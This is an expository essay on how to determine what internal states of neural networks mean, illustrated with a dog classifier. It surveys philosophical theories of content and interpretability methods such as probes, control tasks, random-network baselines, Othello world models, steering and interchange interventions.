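When a photograph of a cat activates the state that the engineer found, the state is right if it means "this is a mammal" and wrong if it means "this is a dog". Ten thousand more cat photographs would not settle which it means, because both interpretations are consistent with the state activating every time. By calling it a mammal state, the engineer has assumed the first interpretation.

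Statistics alone can't settle it either. Write *s* for the state being active. A weaker proposition is never less probable than a stronger one, so

$$P(\text{dog}\mid s)\le P(\text{mammal}\mid s)\le P(\text{animal}\mid s).$$

If a state means whatever is most probable when it is active, the weaker candidate is always at least as probable as the stronger one, and the content shrinks towards "there is something in this photograph". If a state instead means the most specific thing it guarantees, its content would be "dog" on the developers' collection, where every mammal was a dog, but could be no more specific than "mammal" on a collection that included cats. Someone therefore has to decide which collection counts. Switching the state off doesn't settle whether it means "dog" or "mammal", because the network's output depends on the state in either case, so the engineer needs a theory of content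 as well as measurements.

### Chalmers's programme and thought logging

Chalmers particularly needs such a theory, because his programme of propositional interpretability aims to describe AI systems by their propositional attitudes, which are states such as judging, wanting or supposing that something is the case. He proposes thought logging as a concrete goal. A second system would take a full specification of the AI system, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the AI system's attitudes as they change. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

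A log for the dog classifier would have to contain "judges that this is a mammal", "judges that this is a dog", or both. Chalmers notes that a complete log might be infinite, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, at least in the sense of being disposed to. He suggests recording only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. Without some such limit, "mammal" and "animal" could be logged just because "dog" entails them, and their presence would reveal nothing about how the network works. Chalmers also describes reason logging, which would add links from each attitude to the ones it supports. For the classifier, a link from "mammal" to "dog" would show that it reaches the stronger proposition on the basis of the weaker.

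The log requires what philosophers call psychosemantics, an account of when a physical or computational state has a particular content. Chalmers says that no complete account exists. Most partial accounts rely on the information a state carries (roughly, what it correlates with) or on its use (roughly, what it goes on to cause), and many now rely on both. He thinks that information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy, and that use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves the content indeterminate. Chalmers is willing to say that even a thermostat represents the temperature, but whether a state with content is also a belief is a separate question.

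### Use inside the network

One way to decide what a state means is to look at what the network does with it. Outward behaviour is a poor guide. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, recalls Clever Hans, a horse who tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for 7 × 2, but was reading unintended cues from his handler and the crowd. Grzankowski argues that researchers who want to know whether a language model understands anything must study its activations and weights, because how it reaches an answer matters as well as the answer.

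Boge (2024) offers a definition that suits this approach in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Concepts have causal roles. For example, someone who has the concept *dog* will say "look, a dog" in the right circumstances and will expect the animal to respond to "sit". Part of a network is a functional concept proxy, relative to a set of tasks *T*, if it plays all the causal roles of the concept in every task in *T* but fails to do so in some task outside *T*. These proxies are parts of a network, unlike the independent proxies described earlier, which are propositions.

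The definition is deliberately permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a functional proxy for *person*, although its makers put it there. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop such proxies themselves. His main evidence comes from 2018 experiments by Bau and colleagues on a network that generates pictures. They found units whose activity matched the trees in its pictures, and the more of these units they set to zero, the fewer trees the network drew.

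Let *T* be the developers' collection of photographs. On *T*, the engineer's state sorts photographs as the concept *dog* would. It stops doing so when a cat appears, so it fits Boge's definition of a proxy for *dog* relative to *T*. But the state also sorts as the concept *mammal* would, and it continues to do so on cats and horses. Boge does not discuss weaker and stronger candidates, but his definition suggests choosing the concept whose role the state plays over the wider range of tasks, which here is *mammal*. More generally, if nothing later in the network responds differently to dogs and cats, it is hard to see how the difference could belong to the content on a view based only on use. Use therefore often favours the weaker candidate.

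Determining content by use leaves little room for mistakes. Suppose the state also activates for teddy bears, and the later layers treat teddy bears like cats. By the same reasoning, the state means "this is a mammal or a teddy bear", and every further false alarm adds another alternative. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe people who reason this way and end up crediting AI systems with enormous disjunctive contents that no human could express. A state whose content expands to cover each of its errors can never be wrong, yet many philosophers regard the capacity to misrepresent as essential to representation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*.

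Someone who thinks use fixes a state's content can reply that the state's role is a pattern across many tasks, and that "mammal" describes the pattern well enough for activation by a teddy bear to count as an error. This reply works when errors are few, but it doesn't clearly settle the content of a state that is active for all dogs, most cats and one horse in three.

Boge goes further and doubts that such states have contents at all. Some units in the picture-generating network produced greyish-violet smudges, and the network added these to bedrooms as if they belonged there along with the beds. A person would never learn that smudges go with beds. Boge concludes that the network had learned correlations between patches of pixels, without any concept of a bed. This seems too quick, because the smudges could come from the way the network draws. Someone with a shaky hand may draw stray lines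 around every bed and still know what a bed is. Boge himself asks only for caution about crediting networks with concepts.

### Training history and labels

Cappelen and Dever think it is a mistake to look for content in the computations. They compare it to studying the atoms, molecules and threads of a banknote to find out why it is valuable. The note is valuable because of how people use it and the institutions that back it. They argue that what a state represents likewise depends partly on its relations to things outside the system, a view philosophers call externalism.

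Their model is Saul Kripke's account of names. Parents name a baby Richard Feynman, and the name passes from speaker to speaker. A later speaker who knows only that Feynman is a famous physicist still refers to him by using the name, though nothing in the speaker's head singles him out. The reference depends on the event that attached the name to him and on the chain of speakers since.

Cappelen and Dever apply this to SmartCredit, an imaginary network that gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550 and refuses her a mortgage. Its programmers started with a generic network and a large set of past cases that people had marked "high risk" or "low risk". Training compared the network's output for each case with the mark and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. Cappelen and Dever hold that this training attached the output to the property of being high risk, much as a naming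 ceremony attaches a name to a baby. SmartCredit had no such ceremony and never intended to refer to anything, but they regard those details as peculiar to humans.

By this reasoning, the classifier's answer "dog" means that the photograph shows a dog, because the developers labeled photographs according to whether they showed dogs. This is the stronger candidate, so the answer about the cat is false.

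Cappelen and Dever imagine that a programmer, Pat, wrongly marks three people who repaid their loans, A, B and C, as high risk. The property shared by all the cases marked "high risk" is then "high risk, or one of A, B and C", while the property Pat intended to mark is "high risk". A theory of content could use either property. For the dog classifier, this choice determines the content even if the developers made no errors. The photographs marked "dog" all show dogs, but they also all show mammals and animals. The "not dog" photographs rule out "animal", because some of them show birds and fish, but they do not rule out "mammal". The training data therefore support "mammal" and "dog" equally well, and only the developers' intention favors "dog", the stronger candidate.

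One objection is that content fixed by the developers' intentions does not help predict what a network will do. Suppose a second team collects the same photographs and sorts them into the same two piles, but means the first pile to be mammals rather than dogs. If it trains an identical network in the same way, it gets identical weights. The two networks would then give the same answer to every photograph, including any photograph of a cat, even though the first network's output would mean "dog" and the second's would mean "mammal".

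Externalists accept such results. Chalmers recalls Hilary Putnam's story of a distant planet where the lakes are filled with a different chemical that looks just like water. People there who are just like us have thoughts about that chemical, not about water. On this view, content determines when an output is a mistake. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a stop sign with a few pieces of coloured tape on it. The tape can make an image classifier fail on a sign that any driver would recognize, but this is a misclassification only if the system was supposed to detect stop signs. Chalmers thinks that mental states have both a wide content, which depends on the surroundings, and a narrow content, which depends only on what is inside. In an image classifier, the wide content of a state could be "dog", while the narrow content would be closer to "a thing that looks like this".

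Cappelen and Dever doubt that we can avoid the problem by doing without content and treating the output simply as evidence that a dog is present. The network responds to some complicated structural property of photographs, and its record in training gives little reason to expect that property to accompany dogs in new photographs. Anyone who uses the output as evidence still has to work out what it is evidence of, and in this case it is better evidence of a mammal than of a dog.

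This theory is also of limited use to the engineer, because Cappelen and Dever developed it for outputs and leave internal states for later as a harder problem. They say that even if SmartCredit tells the bank that Lucie is high risk, their account doesn't explain why. Similarly, the owner of the horse Clever Hans spent years teaching him sums and rewarding correct totals, so an externalist might well say that fourteen taps meant fourteen. It would not follow that anything in the horse represented 7 × 2. In the same way, the developers' labels support "dog" as the meaning of the classifier's answer, but they don't show that the state behind the answer also means "dog".

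### The function the state was selected for

A doorbell with faulty wiring may ring when nobody is there. Feser (2010), summarizing Fred Dretske, explains that people still take the ring to mean that someone has pressed the button because the doorbell's function is to indicate this. Its makers gave it that function. Dretske hoped that biology could provide functions that nobody had assigned, and that these would explain how a natural state can be wrong about something.

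One of his examples is a marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, these line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide the bacterium downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill it. A bar magnet held above the water guides it up instead, and the oxygen kills it. The internal magnets may then be misrepresenting where the safe water is, or they may be correctly representing the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, in which case the bacterium is merely unlucky.

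Most of the debate has been about frogs, as Allen's *A Tale of Two Froggies* points out. A frog will snap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect, including dangled meat or a passing pellet. It will starve if it is surrounded by flies that don't move. Some state in its visual system triggers the snap, and philosophers disagree about whether that state means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". "Food" is weaker than "fly", if we count every fly as frog food. "Small dark moving thing" is an independent proxy for both, because a dead fly is food that doesn't move, and a pellet moves but isn't food.

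Ruth Millikan argues that a state's content depends on whatever uses the state. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates her approach with monkeys that run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up when they hear an eagle alarm and look down when they hear a snake alarm. Each call means whatever condition would make the listeners' response good for their survival. A frog's snap helps the frog only if it catches something nutritious, so on this approach the frog's state means "food", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

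Karen Neander looks instead at what produces the state. In her view, the visual system has the function of carrying information, which it can do only for features it can respond to. According to *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, a review of her book, she works through the processing that leads toads to snap at prey and concludes that the relevant states represent something small, dark and moving. The toad's eye cannot detect nutrition, so on this account a toad that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly. Its visual system would be wrong only if the state became active for something large, pale or still. This fits how biologists explain toad vision, though it seems odd to anyone who thinks the toad has been fooled.

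Training resembles selection in that it shapes a network's states according to how much they help reduce its errors. It calculates which small changes to the weights should lower the error and then makes them. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that the training of language models meets the requirement that representations emerge from a selective process. If the same is true of the classifier, Millikan would ask when the later layers' use of the state succeeded during training. It succeeded when there was a dog, because only then did "dog" match the label. Neander would ask what the earlier layers learned to respond to, which could be "mammal" or something more visual, such as a certain outline of ears and muzzle.

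Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that selection cannot separate properties that always occurred together. If nearly every small dark moving thing around the frog's ancestors was food, the evolutionary history is the same whether we say frogs were selected for catching food or for catching small dark moving things. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes this objection as a leading reason to think that attempts to explain content in natural terms may be doomed. In the classifier's case, a dog detector and a mammal detector score exactly the same on the developers' collection, so training could not have favoured one over the other for its accuracy.

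A defender can reply that the labels tracked dogs. If the collection had contained a cat, its label would have been "not dog", and a state that led to the answer "dog" would have raised the error. So the presence of dogs, not of mammals as such, made the state useful. This is a good reply about what counted as success in training. It is less convincing about what the state came to represent, because the collection contained no cats, and training on them would have changed the state.

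Dretske's theory tries to combine function with information. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, for Dretske, a state carries the information that *p* only if the probability of *p*, given the state and suitable background conditions, is 1. The state then represents whatever information it carried at the end of the learning period. This allows for later mistakes, since the state can still mean "dog" after cats appear. But at the end of the classifier's training, the probability of a mammal was 1 whenever the probability of a dog was, so the state carried both pieces of information. The standard is also so strict that a single training photograph of a fur coat, if it activated the state, would have brought both probabilities below 1. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to join correlation with function fails, although he thinks the failure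 points towards a better theory.

In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner sees a persistent tension in backward-looking theories. The more closely they tie a state's content to what triggered it during learning, the more definite the content becomes and the less room there is for error. He instead bases content on how a system detects and corrects its own errors. If the classifier kept learning after release and adjusted itself whenever users rejected its answers about cats, that would be a reason to say its state had represented "dog" all along. There is no such reason in the original example, because the classifier's weights are frozen.

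If the state does mean "dog", it is wrong about nearly every cat, and in the same way each time. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that theories such as those of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan cannot easily allow for errors this regular. Her example is colour experience, which has always been wrong if nothing has the colour it appears to have. The classifier is an easier case for these theories, because its state was reliably right about dogs during training and became reliably wrong only when the photographs changed.

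A different objection applies to any theory that relies on history. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* discusses a well-known thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of a person. The copy has no past, so on these theories its thoughts are about nothing, which many people find absurd. The equivalent for a network would be random starting weights that happened to match the classifier's. Engineers can reasonably ignore that coincidence. They normally duplicate a network by copying its file, so the copy's weights come from the same training as the original's.

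### The interpretation that makes the best sense of the whole

An interpreter can assign all of a system's attitudes together, choosing the set that makes the best sense of everything the system does. Donald Davidson set out this project for human beings in 1973 and called it "radical interpretation". The interpreter starts with a stranger's behaviour and works out their beliefs, desires and meanings together, assuming that the stranger is mostly right and mostly rational. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a similar method, in which one treats a system as having the beliefs and desires it rationally ought to have and sees how well this predicts what it does. Chalmers prefers David Lewis's version, which lets the interpreter use every physical fact about the system, including a network's weights and activations.

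If we interpret the classifier as mostly right, "mammal" does well because it makes the state correct about cats, but "animal" does at least as well, by the inequality at the start of this section. Timothy Williamson has a different reason for rejecting a rule that maximizes true beliefs. In his example, as Cappelen and Dever retell it, Alex believes that faces reveal character. He looks at Bea and thinks "she is F, G and H", but Bea is none of these. Ceres, who lives in New Zealand, is all three. If the best interpretation were the one with the most true beliefs, Alex would be thinking about Ceres, which is absurd. Williamson proposes that interpreters should maximize knowledge instead. Alex can know by looking that Bea is in front of him, but he has no way of knowing anything about Ceres.

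Cappelen and Dever change whose knowledge counts. People ascribe contents to AI systems in order to learn things, so they propose choosing the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the interpreter. They use this to settle a choice between a stronger and a weaker content for SmartCredit. Its training could penalize errors in more than one way. If the network gives a genuinely high-risk customer a probability *p* of being high risk, two common penalties are

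$$\text{Brier score: } 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{log-loss: } -\log_{10} p.$$

When *p* falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the Brier score rises by less than 2%, from 1.960 to 1.996, while the log-loss rises by half, from 2 to 3. Training with log-loss therefore discourages confident errors more strongly. Cappelen and Dever imagine that, if SmartCredit is especially bad at judging bitcoin speculators, a theory based on the Brier score would take the system's output to mean "high risk", while one based on log-loss would take it to mean "high risk or a bitcoin speculator". The second meaning is weaker in the strict sense.

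Which reading gives the bank more knowledge depends on its customers. If many are speculators, the weaker reading may give it more, because it is true of more of them. If hardly any are, the stronger reading gives it more, because the bank can also infer the weaker claim from it. The bank's plans matter too, since "high risk or a bitcoin speculator" is not a good reason to refuse Lucie a loan. Similarly, users of the dog classifier would learn most in a kennel that boards only dogs if its answer means "dog", but with photographs from the public they would learn more if it means "mammal". Moving the network from one setting to the other could therefore change what its answer means.

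Some philosophers reject the approach for this reason. Neander, in *Why I'm Not a Content Pragmatist*, argues that a view on which content depends on our explanatory purposes is unstable, and that under pressure it threatens to turn into one of its rivals. The classifier's answer about the cat shows how. If there is no fact about whether the answer is a mistake, the classifier has no content, and people only talk as if it did. If there is a fact because of how the developers trained the classifier, then the training, rather than the interpreter's purposes, determines the content.

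*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises a related objection to Chalmers's programme. W. V. Quine and Davidson saw that incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well. If that is true of an AI system, there may be no unique sequence of thoughts for a thought log to record, and the log would partly reflect the choices of whoever built it. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up interpretivism, the view that attitudes are whatever the best interpretation ascribes, or find constraints strict enough to rule out all but one interpretation.

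Three interpretations fit every answer the dog classifier gives. On the first, its internal state and its answer "dog" both mean "mammal", so it is right when it answers "dog" for a cat. On the second, both mean "dog", and it is bad at telling dogs from cats. On the third, the state means "mammal" but the answer means "dog", and the network in effect treats every mammal it sees as a dog. Davidson compared such alternatives to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. But changing the scale never makes an accurate thermometer wrong, whereas changing the interpretation can make the classifier wrong about cats.

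Looking inside the network can reduce the number of possible interpretations. If the engineer found a separate state for the assumption that mammals are dogs, the third interpretation would gain support. But the abstract argues that even a system's internal organization may leave several interpretations open. Researchers who study mechanisms face a similar problem because more than one mechanism can fit the same computations.

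The third interpretation is nevertheless useful in practice because it gives the state the meaning its use supports and the answer the meaning the labels support. The engineer can use "mammal" to predict what the network will do with a cat, and the developers can still count the result as an error. But it is also the only one of the three on which the network goes from a weaker proposition to a stronger one, so convenience alone doesn't justify adopting it.

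| What fixes the content | Candidate for the dog classifier | When a cat activates the state | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use inside the network | "mammal", if later layers treat dogs and cats alike | The state is right | It leaves little room for error |
| Training history and labels | "dog", at least for the answer | The answer is wrong | It relies on the developers' intentions and was not designed for internal states |
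| Selected function | "dog" if success in later layers counts; "mammal" or a visual proxy if the response of earlier layers counts | The state is wrong on the first reading and may be right on the second | The training collection did not separate the candidates |
| Best overall interpretation | "dog" in a kennel, "mammal" for the public's photographs, if the users' knowledge decides | It depends on the setting | Several interpretations can fit equally well |

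## Testing that a state carries a proposition and drives predictions

A state can contain information that the network never uses. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical copy of a language model with one extra neuron. The neuron takes the value +1 when the subject of a sentence is feminine and −1 when it is masculine, but it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, but deleting the neuron would not change any output. The dog classifier could also contain a state that separates dogs from everything else and still base its answers on its mammal state. The engineer therefore has to test first whether the information is present, and then whether the classifier uses it.

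### Probes and control labels

To build a probe for "dog", the engineer records the classifier's activations at one layer for a few thousand photographs and trains the probe to identify which ones show dogs. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. The engineer then scores the probe on photographs not used to train it.

A probe can score highly for "dog" even if the network has no state that carries that proposition. In the developers' collection, every mammal is a dog, so the probe can succeed by reading the mammal state. A powerful enough probe could also learn to recognize dogs itself. The early layers of an image network still hold most of the detail in the picture, so the probe could learn from them much as it could from the raw pixels, even if nothing later in the network separates dogs from cats.

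Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give each word an arbitrary label, so that a probe can succeed only through its own ability to memorize, and compare the scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the arbitrary labels}.$$

For the classifier, the engineer could give arbitrary labels to beagles, poodles, parrots, kettles and so on. A probe that scores 97% on "dog" and 60% on the arbitrary labels has a selectivity of 37 points. If it scored 90% on the arbitrary labels, its success with "dog" would be much less impressive. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for identifying parts of speech were more selective than probes made from small neural networks, at similar accuracy.

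The check has a weakness, because the activations may still contain the information needed to predict arbitrary labels. If they identify the word, a probe can learn which label goes with it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on arbitrary parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones.

Researchers still use control labels, but some now design them to rule out a specific alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would recover the answer when transplanted. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe might have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position and trained control probes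 on the result. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. If most of the dogs in the developers' photographs were standing on grass, the engineer could similarly shuffle the "dog" labels among photographs with the same background.

### Probing untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately run many standard statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar failure, in which an interpretability method finds a plausible explanation in a network with random weights.

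One set of experiments used BERT, an older language model. The researchers fitted linear probes to each layer to detect whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences. They then did the same with 20 copies of BERT whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. To compare the trained network with the random ones, they calculated

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{20+1}.$$

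Probes on every layer of the trained network did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. A random network still mixes the words of a sentence into its activations, so a probe can presumably learn for itself that some words tend to appear in bad reviews. In a second experiment, which probed for parts of speech in 500 sentences, only the middle layers passed the test against random networks.

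The experiment shows that doing better than guessing is weak evidence that training produced a representation. BERT may still represent whether a review is positive. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network that matches the trained one is enough to push the result above the usual 5% threshold. The later layers also showed a clear trend away from the random networks.

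In a third experiment, researchers probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. They kept the trained embeddings, the vectors with which the model first encodes each word, and randomized only the layers that follow. The embeddings alone predicted location much better than chance, and the final trained layers did better than their randomized versions. Keeping the embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything, whereas randomizing the whole network tests only whether training matters at all. An untrained image classifier also passes on colours and edges, so a probe of it might separate many dogs from fish and kettles.

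### Testing truth probes on new subjects

A probe can pass these checks and still rely on something peculiar to the examples it learned from. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) looked for this problem in probes meant to detect whether a language model treats a statement as true. They tested 16 open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on statements about where cities are, what medicines treat and what words mean. The statements on each topic included true and false ones, about half of them negated, and others about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," which no model could have learned to be true or false.

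Earlier truth probes mostly sorted statements into true and false, using the activations at the last token (the final word or punctuation mark). Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad adapted three of them to output "neither" when the result was inconclusive. They compared these with their own probe, sAwMIL, which uses every token and combines separate detectors for "true", "false" and "neither". The older probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on but worse on others, and they often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. sAwMIL did better on both the original and the new subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, as they would be if truth were a single scale from false to true.

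However, the "neither" detector may respond to a proxy. "Staakess" is an unfamiliar name, so a detector for unfamiliar names would sort many of these statements correctly without detecting whether the model has an answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented cases need further validation. They also point out that people assigned the labels. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that had never encountered Bissau would have no reason to treat it as false. A probe that classifies it correctly may therefore reflect how people labelled such statements rather than how the model represents them.

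### Black and white, mine and yours

A probe can detect only properties that someone has labelled. The standard example is a network trained on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network of the kind used for language on 20 million random legal games of Othello, written as lists of squares. It never saw a board or the rules. Before training, its first choice of next move was illegal 93.29% of the time; after training, 0.01%. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate on games with the excluded opening was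 0.02%.

They then used probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% error on an untrained network. Probes with two layers, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The network seemed to represent the board in a form that no linear probe could read.

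In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the probes linear but changed the disc labels from black and white to "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "yours" (belonging to the opponent). Accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

A little algebra explains the difference. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Then

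$$m = c\,t$$

is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Because *t*² = 1, it follows that *c* = *m t*. A probe that has only *m* and *t* to work with must multiply them to recover the colour, and a linear probe can't do that. The two-layer probes could apparently do the multiplication themselves, and so they found "black" in a network that stored "mine". With hindsight, the rules of the game suggested the better candidate. As *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out, anyone working out the legal moves needs to know only which discs belong to the player about to move.

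"Square E6 holds a black disc" and "square E6 holds a disc of the player about to move" are different propositions, and neither is weaker than the other. With a black disc on E6, both are true if black is about to move, but only the first is true if white is. A weaker proposition is "E6 holds a disc", which each of them entails. The network carries this one too. A linear probe partway through its first layer could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. But knowing which squares are occupied is not enough to work out which moves are legal.

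Both teams also changed the network's state. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until their probe classified a disc as the opposite colour. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine" or "yours". Both teams then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

| Change to the board | Average errors with no edit | Older step-by-step method | Added vector |
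|---|---|---|---|
| A disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| A disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

These edits show that the network uses the state, but they don't show that its content is "mine" rather than "black". In any given position the player to move is fixed, so changing a disc's colour also changes whose disc it is. The evidence for "mine" is that such a simple probe can read it, and that some parts of the network attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

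The board state explains only part of how the network predicts legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board becomes readable. Nanda and colleagues suggest it may use a simpler method late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But edits to the board state also worked in those positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network may use more than one method.

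### Removing the state or pushing it

To test whether the dog classifier uses its mammal state, the engineer can remove the state, push it in some direction, or replace it with its value from another photograph.

The simplest way to remove a state is to set it to zero. But the state may never be zero on real photographs, and in that case a wrong answer may come from general damage and have little to do with losing "mammal". Another method, resampling, replaces the state with values from other inputs. The choice of method can change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that zeroing and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons. The engineer can check for general damage by removing random states of the same size, and by testing whether the classifier also gets worse at things unrelated to mammals.

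Pushing a state along a direction, usually called steering, can also change outputs in ways unrelated to the target. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore compared each correct answer with a random control. After the words "The city of Riga is in", they pushed the activations towards "true" and then away from it. Each time, they measured the change Δ in the log-probability of the correct continuation, "Latvia", and of a random continuation of the same length. The effect specific to the correct answer is

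$$\left(\Delta^{+}_{\text{correct}}-\Delta^{-}_{\text{correct}}\right)-\left(\Delta^{+}_{\text{random}}-\Delta^{-}_{\text{random}}\right),$$

where + and − mark the two directions of the push. A push that made every continuation more likely by the same amount would score zero.

This effect, standardized and combined across the 48 pairings of a model with a collection of statements, was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for the simplest of the older probes. Another older probe scored 0.411, even though it had done poorly on new subjects. A direction can therefore influence the right outputs without reliably showing whether a new statement is true.

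### Swapping states between inputs

Swapping a state between two inputs allows a more exact test. In causal abstraction, the framework most researchers use for this, they write down a simple algorithm that might describe the network and match each of its intermediate variables to a state. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. The input that the network is processing is the base, and the input that supplies the new value is the source. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree:

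$$\text{IIA}=\frac{\text{number of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree}}{\text{total number of swaps}}.$$

*Parasite Features* gives the example of adding two-digit numbers. The proposed algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the result is above 9, and then adds the tens digits and any carry. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 91, and the source is 18 + 11, where the carry is 0. Putting the source's carry into the base sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. In the table below, the other sums and all of the network's answers are invented.

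| Base | Source | Carry before and after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Network's answer | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 | yes |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 0 → 1 | 39 | 39 | yes |
| 35 + 48 | 52 + 16 | 1 → 0 | 73 | 83 | no |
| 52 + 16 | 41 + 23 | 0 → 0 | 68 | 68 | yes |

The IIA is 3/4. In the last row, the carry stays the same, so the network would pass that row even if the swapped state had nothing to do with carrying. Without that row, the IIA is 2/3. A test made up mostly of such pairs would give almost any state a high IIA.

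Swaps between the developers' photographs can't separate "dog" from "mammal" either, because an algorithm with either variable would get the same IIA.

### How a successful swap can mislead

Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers often swap a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a swap can activate a dormant pathway, which the network does not use on normal inputs. They gave the example of a network with three hidden units. The first unit copies the input *x* but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, but the output includes twice its value. The third copies *x* and passes it to the output. The hidden state is therefore (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 2·0 + *x* = *x*.

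Now take the source input *x*′ and swap along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden state becomes

$$\left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right),$$

and the output is 2·(*x*′ − *x*)/2 + *x* = *x*′. The swap has changed the output exactly as if the direction carried the input, although the network really uses only the third unit. The difference between the inputs came from a unit with no effect on the output, and the swap moved that difference into a unit that is normally inactive.

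As a check, Makelov and colleagues recommend dropping the part of the direction that can't affect the output and repeating the swap. In this network that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears. Another check is to swap the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which swapping along one misleading direction in a component of a language model reduced the gap between the model's scores for two names by 46.7%, while swapping the component's whole state changed it by only 8%.

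Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can still be meaningful. A direction that carries a variable may include a part that does not affect later layers, so finding an inactive part does not alone prove an illusion. This is a fair objection to treating every such part as a defect, but it does not apply to the direction in the three-unit example, because the second unit normally carries no signal.

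Researchers can also get a high IIA by making the match between algorithm and network too flexible. They usually look for a variable with an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates that should give the variable a few coordinates of its own. They swap those coordinates and then reverse the change. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that gives the same answers. The main assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations and that, for every required output, each layer has a state that would produce it. An unlimited map can then act roughly as a lookup table that sends each combination of inputs to a state that produces the right output.

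In practice, even maps that are far from unlimited can give misleading results. The researchers gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". With sufficiently complicated maps, they got near-perfect IIA from models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models that were too small to do the task. Testing on new sentences with familiar names did not reveal the problem, but IIA was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared while the map was being learned.

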